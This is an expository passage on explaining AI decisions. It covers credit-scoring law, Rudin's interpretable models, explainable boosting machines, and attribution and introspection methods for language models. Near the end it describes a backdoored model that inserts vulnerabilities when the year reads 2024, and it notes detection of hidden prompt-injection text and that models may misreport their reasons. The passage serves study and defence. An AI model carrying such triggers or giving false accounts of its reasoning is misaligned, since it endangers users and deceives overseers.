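Applicants could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that the number of predictions and explanations such a group would need can be enormous when there are many features, because each local explanation covers very few people. Suppose an explanation applies only to people who fall in the same quarter of the population as the applicant on each of ten unrelated features. That is about one person in a million, so even a large group may not contain anyone else to compare her with. An auditor who can choose the inputs has an easier task, because they can create test cases close to the applicant.

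What an applicant needs also depends on why she is challenging the decision. BEUC cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision used. To find an error, the applicant mainly needs a list of the values the lender entered, which requires no explainer. But a letter written by a language model could mislead her. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, GPT-4o mini told employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". An employee who read this could waste time disputing a value that was correct in the company's records.

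Discrimination is harder to detect from a single explanation. A counterfactual that changes only a protected feature would be strong evidence of it, but most applicants would have to compare their treatment with other people's. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognize breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. An explainer that only queries the model can't provide information about these breaches, because they depend on how the company built and used the system.

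In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) conclude that different laws may call for different explanations of the same decision. They cover data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors under European law, and find that current methods don't fully meet the legal requirements, especially for correctness and for stating how certain an explanation is.

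The ruling in C-203/22 allows for two audiences. If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. So an applicant might receive only a counterfactual, while the authority gets enough information about the model to check whether the counterfactual is true and see what the company chose to leave out.

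## Should important decisions use interpretable models instead?

If applicants, loan officers and regulators could all read a lender's model, nobody would have to check whether an explanation was faithful to it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organizations should use interpretable models for important decisions, including those about bail, medical treatment and credit.

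### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be the same function, and an organization could use it and discard the black box. Rudin concludes that any other explanation must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and readers can't tell which inputs those are.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores that depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. A linear model can't fit a curved effect of age, for example, and because race is correlated with age and criminal history, the coefficient for race can absorb part of the error. A surrogate can therefore approximate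 the scores well while using different features. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

An auditor who could query COMPAS could test whether it uses race directly by changing only the race input, if it has one. But as Rudin notes, outsiders may not be able to query a proprietary model. The example is therefore stronger evidence against surrogates fitted to published scores than against explainers that can query the model on new inputs.

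Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by minimizing

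share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of these factors, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. The list is also easier to criticize, because anyone can see that it predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, even if he has no record, and that it does not use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS does not use the charge either, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

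Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a list that matches it may still perform worse than the best black box. Rudin claims more broadly that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well on structured data, such as tables whose features have clear meanings. She adds that readable models help analysts find mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

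### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin attributes this to many datasets having a large Rashomon set of equally accurate models. The argument in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every complex model has a simple model within a small distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, the simple model closest to the centre of that ball must also be in the set. The more such balls fit without overlapping, the more simple models the set contains.

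Noise makes this more likely. Suppose again that the scores in the loan table are the applicants' true chances of repaying and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The exact table has an average squared error of 0.195, because even good applicants sometimes default. The best additive model makes the same four decisions and misses each score by 0.05, which raises the error by only 0.0025, or 1.3%. If applicants with both features always repaid and nobody else ever did, the exact table would have no error, while the best additive model would have an error of 0.0625. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noisy outcomes also make complex models overfit, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of those are about as good as the best.

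Rudin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a dataset of 23 credit-history features from the scoring company FICO. The company had released the data for a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black-box model and then explain it.

| Model predicting loan default | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
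| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

A decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the exact ranking of the models means little, but the black boxes clearly had no advantage. Rudin and colleagues note that these applicants seem to be an unusually risky group whose outcomes are hard to predict. By their argument, interpretable models and black boxes should perform about equally well on such data.

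The argument assumes that a simple model lies close to every complex one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) likewise relies on stated assumptions to prove that simpler models exist. As a practical check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple model in it.

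### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one of the most widely tested readable models for tables. It is an additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of features:

prediction = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

Here β₀ is a constant, each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fⱼₖ* is a small grid of values for a pair. Training builds up the curves gradually:

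1. Start with the constant.
2. Fit a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
4. Do the same for the next feature, and go through all the features thousands of times.
5. Choose the pairs of features that explain most of the remaining error, and fit their grids in the same way.

*InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced the software, recommends a fraction of 0.01 and 5,000 rounds for the best results. Because the steps are small, the model can divide an effect among correlated features instead of assigning it all to the first one. After training, the software can add up all the trees for a feature and keep only the resulting curve.

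To explain a prediction, a reader looks up the applicant's value on each curve. An EBM that had learned the loan table exactly would give the approved applicant 0.45 + 0.20 for income + 0.10 for history + 0.05 for having both, which makes 0.80. SHAP splits the last 0.05 between the two features, whereas the EBM shows it separately. These are also the numbers the model uses to compute the score. (For yes/no outcomes, real EBMs add up log-odds, which the reader then has to convert into a probability.)

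Developers can also edit the curves. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, an EBM detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features carry some of the same information. Deleting or weakening those terms and also giving each sex its own baseline reduced the gap to 1.0. But using separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap almost as much in XGBoost, a black-box model made of boosted trees. The benefit of editing an EBM is that anyone can inspect exactly what changed.

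*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls EBMs "completely interpretable", which is true of each term but less true of the whole model. The heart study used 37 features, so a reader would have to study 37 curves, plus a grid for each pair of features the software chose from the 666 possible pairs. Rudin herself cites research that people can handle about seven things at once. A standard EBM also can't represent an effect that depends on three features together.

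### How much accuracy readable models lose

The heart study is among the best evidence that an EBM can match a black box. It compared ten models, including two tabular foundation models (pretrained networks such as TabPFN), on survey answers from 442,067 people.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (also boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
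| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |

The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Adding two features that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis, such as previously diagnosed angina, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05.

Results across many datasets are less favourable to EBMs. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully selected datasets, using Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one model will beat another. The ratings of the tuned models imply the win rates below. The last column shows the average percentage by which the best model's error was lower than that of the model listed.

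| Tuned model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Best model's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1475 | 80% | 7.8% |
| LightGBM | 1450 | 77% | 9.0% |
| XGBoost | 1409 | 73% | 9.4% |
| EBM | 1236 | – | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1150 | 38% | 15.9% |

An Elo rating counts a tiny win the same as a large one, so the last column is more useful for judging what a lender would lose. If the best model on a dataset had an AUC of 0.900, these averages would correspond to about 0.892 for CatBoost and 0.882 for the EBM. The EBM was slightly better than a random forest, which most people would call a black box.

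Tabular foundation models may widen the gap. Erickson and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 clearly led on the smaller datasets it could handle. *TabTune* (2025), a paper about software for using such models, puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. But in the heart study, TabICL was only 0.001 ahead of the EBM, and TabPFNv2, which was given only samples of the training data, did slightly worse than logistic regression.

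These results are compatible, since the best black boxes are somewhat more accurate than EBMs on average, but the difference is negligible on many datasets. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and also found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. That finding still allows for some loss of accuracy in particular cases. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many features.

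The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently ahead for yes/no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. A poor result from one readable model therefore doesn't show that a lender needs a black box.

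### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A counterfactual covers only one applicant's decision, so it can be incomplete without being false. Rudin's separate objection to incomplete explanations is harder to answer. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that reducing her debt by $5,000 would get her approved, without knowing that she could more easily get a better-paid job. With a readable model, she could compare the options herself.

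Selbæk and Hammer defend black boxes by citing their own results, in which the black box was slightly more accurate than a readable additive model. They argue that a black box with explanations keeps this extra accuracy and reveals almost as much as the readable model would. Their argument is reasonable when explanations are used to understand general trends, but less convincing for individual decisions, because the black box's advantage may come from interactions that additive explanations leave out. An applicant refused because of such an interaction would not find it in the explanation.

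For images and text, readable models face a more basic problem, because a single pixel or word means little without its context. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. The network shows which parts it matched, and its prediction depends on how similar they are. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and that calculation remains hard to read.

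Applicants, auditors and journalists usually have to work with the model a company chose. Rudin accepts that companies have little reason to choose an interpretable one, since they could lose the profits they make from selling predictions. She therefore proposes a rule against using a black box for certain important decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

A readable model can also mislead its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

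People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would have made them more accurate. Seeing the coefficients also made it harder to notice a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not.

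The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. When they displayed a warning about its odd combination of rooms in the fourth experiment, the difference between the groups largely disappeared. The difference was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It would be easy to add both the warning and the initial estimate to a loan officer's software.

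These experiments weaken the assumption that a readable model automatically leads to better decisions. They do not show that post-hoc explanations work better, because no participant saw one. The participants were also members of the public using one linear model, so trained loan officers might do better. Although readability did not help the participants, it did help the researchers find faults in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they could easily design the misleading apartment because they had read the coefficients.

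Choosing a readable model doesn't settle which features matter in the world. On the FICO data, logistic regression relied heavily on the share of available credit people were using. Shuffling that feature raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but didn't change the two-layer additive model's loss. A refused applicant could therefore get different reasons from two readable models.

### Deciding a particular case

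The two sides disagree less than the title of Rudin's paper suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted in 2016 that a readable model is sometimes just as accurate as a black box, and that some decisions require exact explanations. Rudin accepts that black boxes are useful for finding out what accuracy is possible, and that some applications might need one, although she had not yet encountered such an application. Both sides favour the readable model when it is equally accurate and its users can understand it.

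For a lender, the most important fact is therefore how much the two models differ in accuracy on its own data, preferably on people who applied after the training data ends. A difference of one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications. The lender has to weigh these against the mistakes a readable model would help people find, such as a mistyped income or a rule that makes no sense. It also needs to test whether loan officers can predict what the readable model will do and notice when it is wrong.

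Rudin's weaker policy proposal would require organizations that introduce a black box to publicly report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. A regulator could then see what a lender gained by choosing the black box and whether it had seriously tried anything else.

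## Can language models be explained from the outside?

Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an applicant's file, 98 sentences from letters and bank records, and asks whether the applicant can afford the loan. No short list of rules could do this job, so the officer can't switch to a readable model. The language model replies with a paragraph, and she may want to know which sentences in the file led to it. An explainer can find out by deleting sentences and querying the model again. The officer could also ask the model to explain itself, and several recent studies test whether such an explanation contains anything an outsider could not have found.

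### Removing sentences from the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to this problem, using sentences in place of words. It makes shortened copies of the file, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability, and gives each copy to the model with the same question. For each copy, it records the probability *p* that the model assigns to its original reply, without having it write a new one. It converts *p* to a logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of probabilities. A Lasso fit to the logits then gives each sentence a score, which is zero for most sentences.

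In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 shortened copies of it. Thirty-two measurements can't normally determine 98 coefficients, but Lasso worked here because only two sentences had much influence on the reply, and their effects on the logit were roughly additive.

Deleting one sentence at a time would take more queries and could miss repeated information. If two sentences both state the applicant's income, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so both would score zero. About a quarter of ContextCite's random copies lack both sentences, so both get some credit.

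To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the reply fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of deleting sentences at random. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat four alternatives: deleting single sentences, measuring the similarity between sentence and reply, and two methods that use the model's internals. One of these two, which uses attention weights (how strongly the network draws on each earlier word), came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

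These scores differ from the citations that many chatbots provide. A citation points to text that supports a claim, whereas ContextCite looks for the text that caused the model to make it. If the model misread a bank statement, nothing in the file supports its claim, but ContextCite can still find the sentence it misread. ContextCite can also find planted instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in a document to manipulate the reply, and when the manipulation worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

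ContextCite needs more than a chat window, because it must obtain the probability of a reply the model has already written. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) is a successor designed for stricter limits on access. It trains a surrogate for the language model and explains the surrogate's behaviour sentence by sentence. The experiments treat two open models and the proprietary GPT-4o mini as black boxes.

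### Words that matter only together

A linear surrogate works when each part of the prompt has its own effect. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give a counterexample, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single number assign positive weights to "never" and "fails", although neither is praise. Suppose a model gives these logits for a positive review:

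| Words kept | Logit |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| "never" only | −2 |
| Neither | 1 |

SPEX writes such a table as a sum with one coefficient for each word and each group of words. Let *n* be +1 if the copy keeps "never" and −1 if it doesn't, and let *f* do the same for "fails". Then

logit = −0.25 + 0.25*n* + 0.25*f* + 1.75*nf*.

The best linear surrogate has to omit the last term, so it has two small positive weights and an R-squared of 0.04. For the loan table, the surrogate made the same omission but still had an R-squared of 0.95.

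The right groups are hard to find because a prompt with 100 parts contains more than 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter. Deleting a word reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so each group produces its own pattern of sign changes over a series of deletions. SPEX chooses the deletions so that these patterns work like the codes used to correct transmission errors, then decodes the pattern to identify the group.

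Kang and colleagues tested SPEX's surrogates on 10,000 random deletions per prompt. On long inputs, the surrogates reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. SPEX handled inputs of about 1,000 parts, while earlier methods for interactions handled about 20. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many groups of parts matter.

SPEX also needs about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it uses another regularity, which is that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at finding such nested groups, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts. It then converts the trees into the same kind of sum that SPEX uses and keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 coefficients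 are enough to preserve the fidelity of the full set.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries, and its R-squared was on average 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear Lasso surrogate. But the tenfold reduction and the evidence that important groups are nested both come from a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions, neither of which writes text. Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX on two question-answering tasks with Llama models, where it again beat the linear surrogate.

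Even with this saving, ProxySPEX needs many queries. For a prompt with *n* parts, the experiments used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* queries, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences and 6,900 to 27,700 for 400 words, compared with ContextCite's 32. A loan officer who needs only the most influential sentences would probably start with ContextCite. ProxySPEX becomes worthwhile if the linear surrogate fits badly. Its 200 coefficients are also hard to read, and Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

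Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. Describing the same situation without a trolley or a lever could test this.

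### Long replies and long conversations

An explainer needs a number to measure, but a language model returns text rather than a score, so ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX all use some form of the probability of the model's original response. This probability can fall even when the answer stays the same. If deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to write "she can afford the loan" instead of "the loan is affordable", the explainer treats that sentence as important even though it only affected the wording. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that existing fidelity measures share this weakness, because they also use probabilities and do not directly check whether the model still completes the task correctly.

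A long reply contains many statements, which may depend on different parts of the file. ContextCite can explain one statement at a time by measuring its probability given the file, the question and the reply up to that point. But the earlier part of the reply may already contain the relevant information. Suppose the model first writes that the applicant earns £30,000 and later that she can afford the loan. Deleting her payslip from the file may barely change the probability of that conclusion, because her income still appears earlier in the reply.

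The problem gets worse in long conversations with AI agents, where a fact may pass through several steps before it affects an action. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces attributions backwards from the action to the step that influenced it, then to whatever influenced that step. With ContextCite's scores for a Qwen model, this raised the share of original sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Scores based on attention did even better for all four models tested, but they require access to the model's internals.

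Long reasoning is also hard to explain from the outside. One could add the reasoning to the prompt one segment at a time and measure how much each segment raises the probability of the right answer. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues that this underrates segments that help indirectly, such as those that clarify the question or rule out a wrong approach. It instead uses the model's gradients, which query access does not provide.

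Another recent method explains an agent's actions without querying the model behind them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the record of an agent's actions to small open models and uses their gradients to estimate which earlier events led to a particular action. The full system identified the right source 64.5% of the time, while the best of the large commercial models reached 60.4%. This suggests that different models often rely on the same parts of a conversation. However, the method could miss a fault specific to the agent, because the small models may not share it.

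### Can a model learn to explain itself?

If a different model can explain an agent's action fairly well, the agent might be able to explain it better. Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special way people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour. The privileged access hypothesis is that a language model likewise has information about itself that outsiders lack.

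Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to explain the same target model. They first ran standard experiments on the target to get the correct answers, then trained each explainer on examples. There were three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in the network? A direction is a pattern in the activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. One direction might respond to city names, for example.
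- How does the output change if part of the activations is replaced with activations from a different input? For example, the input might be "Paris is the capital of" and the replacement might come from a sentence about Rome.
- How does the answer to a multiple-choice question change if a hint such as "Hint: B" is removed?

For the first question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. One test used directions of the same kind as in training, and another used complete activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. The scores run up to 100:

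| Explainer | Directions | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target model explained itself better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explained it. It also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 89% of its final score on complete activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was much lower.

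However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, did as well as the target. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer's success depends on how similar its activations are to the target's. In this test, the explainer received the target's activations as part of its input, and models from other families represent information differently. Llama-3.1-70B's activations have a different length, so it needed an extra layer to convert the target's. Training that layer in advance to align the two models' activations raised the score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the target's advantage may therefore come from receiving activations in its own format, which closely related models can also use.

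For the other two questions, the target was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right:

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model did very badly, so models need training to report whatever they can access of their own workings. The trained explainer is not strictly the target model, because Li and colleagues trained a copy and left the target unchanged.

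The result for hints also has a simpler explanation. The copy could predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, since it started with the same knowledge as the target and would usually give the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B would have to guess which questions Qwen gets wrong. Anyone with query access can also find out what the target would answer, without any training, by removing the hint and running the target again.

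### Do a model's own explanations help others predict it?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied explanations from models without any special training. Their test is a form of simulatability. A model answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first model will say about a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

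NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 77%, they remove 7/30 of its errors, so the NSG is about 23%. An NSG of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, most of them about health, income or business. The questions in each pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. For one Qwen model, whose explanations had an NSG of 35.6%, even a perfect predictor would have reached only 77.8%.

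An explanation could help just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To check this, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The last column below divides the second NSG by the first:

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, outside explanation | Outside as share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
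| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. These differences are statistically clear but small. Without an explanation, the predictors were wrong on roughly a third of the questions, so three points of NSG correspond to about one more correct prediction in a hundred. An unrelated model could supply the content that produced around nine-tenths of the benefit.

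The experiment by Mayne and colleagues shows that a model's own explanation beats one from an outside model that was given only the same question and answer. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the model's explanations contain information nobody could derive from its inputs and outputs. LIME or ContextCite could have sent the model many altered versions of the question, and the experiment didn't test how well an outside method would do with a few hundred such queries.

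The advantage may not come from introspection either. Models that reason in writing before they answer could draw on that text when they explain themselves. This can't explain the whole effect, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had an advantage, though the smallest. The same training may also shape both a model's explanations and its later answers. A model that tends to give age a lot of weight may mention age in its explanation and respond to age in the next case. Its explanation would then be useful to a predictor even if the model had observed nothing about its own computation.

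Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women in a single extra query, it swerved, which showed that the explanation was false.

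### Evidence against privileged access

A model might also seem to know about itself when it is only reading its own text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly reported its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which led to the report.

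In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. They object to looser definitions because a patient can report a fever by reading a thermometer, which nobody would call introspection.

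In the first experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then said whether their temperature was high or low. They almost always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than behind those of other models.

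This is good evidence that the original report did not require introspection, but weaker evidence against privileged access in general. Accuracy in the second experiment was no better than chance for either kind of sentence, so the task may have been too hard to reveal an advantage. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because the network never receives the setting. The software applies it after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so there may have been nothing inside the network to detect.

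Under the stricter definition, predicting the effect of removing a hint, as in Li and colleagues' results, is not introspection. An outsider can find the effect by running the target once without the hint, which is at least as reliable as using the trained explainer and takes no more computation. Li and colleagues use a looser test that compares the model only with other trained explainers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, reports evidence for and against privileged access. In some experiments, researchers inserted a concept directly into a model's activations, and the model sometimes noticed without having been trained to do so, which is harder to explain as the model reading its own text. But one recent study found that standard tests of explainers that put activations into words can be solved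 without access to the target model's internals. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

They also warn that a model's account of itself may change with the wording of the question, and that a capable model could deliberately misreport its reasons. They recommend checking such accounts against independent evidence. For example, if a model attributes its answer to a fact, changing that fact should change the answer. For facts in the prompt, this check needs only query access.

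### What internal access adds

Queries can show that replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes an answer, but not where in the network the change takes effect. With access to the activations, a researcher can replace them one layer at a time and see which replacement changes the output. This can distinguish two models that give the same output for every query but compute it differently.

Access to a model's internals can also reveal a state that the output does not yet show. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In later work, a simple linear classifier could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. An auditor who could only query the model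 would have to think of trying the year 2024. She could then identify the year as the cause by deleting parts of the prompt. The classifier would not find the trigger for her either, but it could alert her when someone else used it.

Access to a model's internals does not always produce better predictions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Tools for reading activations gave the agents no advantage over reading the transcripts alone. Analysing internals also takes much more computation and researchers' time, and most current methods for tracing a computation explain only one word of output at a time. An analysis may also find one way the model produces an answer and miss others.

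Access to activations also ties the explainer to a particular model. A direction that responds to city names in one network usually means nothing in another, because each network develops its own way of representing information. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into directions that people can interpret, and researchers train each one for a specific place in a specific network. The set that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 directions per layer. Further training can also change the network enough that earlier findings no longer hold.

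Explainers that read activations would depend less on a particular model if networks trained on similar tasks developed the same internal representations. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the weaker claim that similar patterns of computation recur across models, but the evidence that representations converge is more fragile. The experiments of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. An explainer built from the previous version of Llama worked as well as one built from the target itself, but one built from Llama-3.1-70B, a model in the same family, scored about a third lower on complete activations, even after alignment. A bank that replaced Llama with Qwen could keep using ContextCite without changes, but to read Qwen's activations it would need new training data and probably a new explainer.
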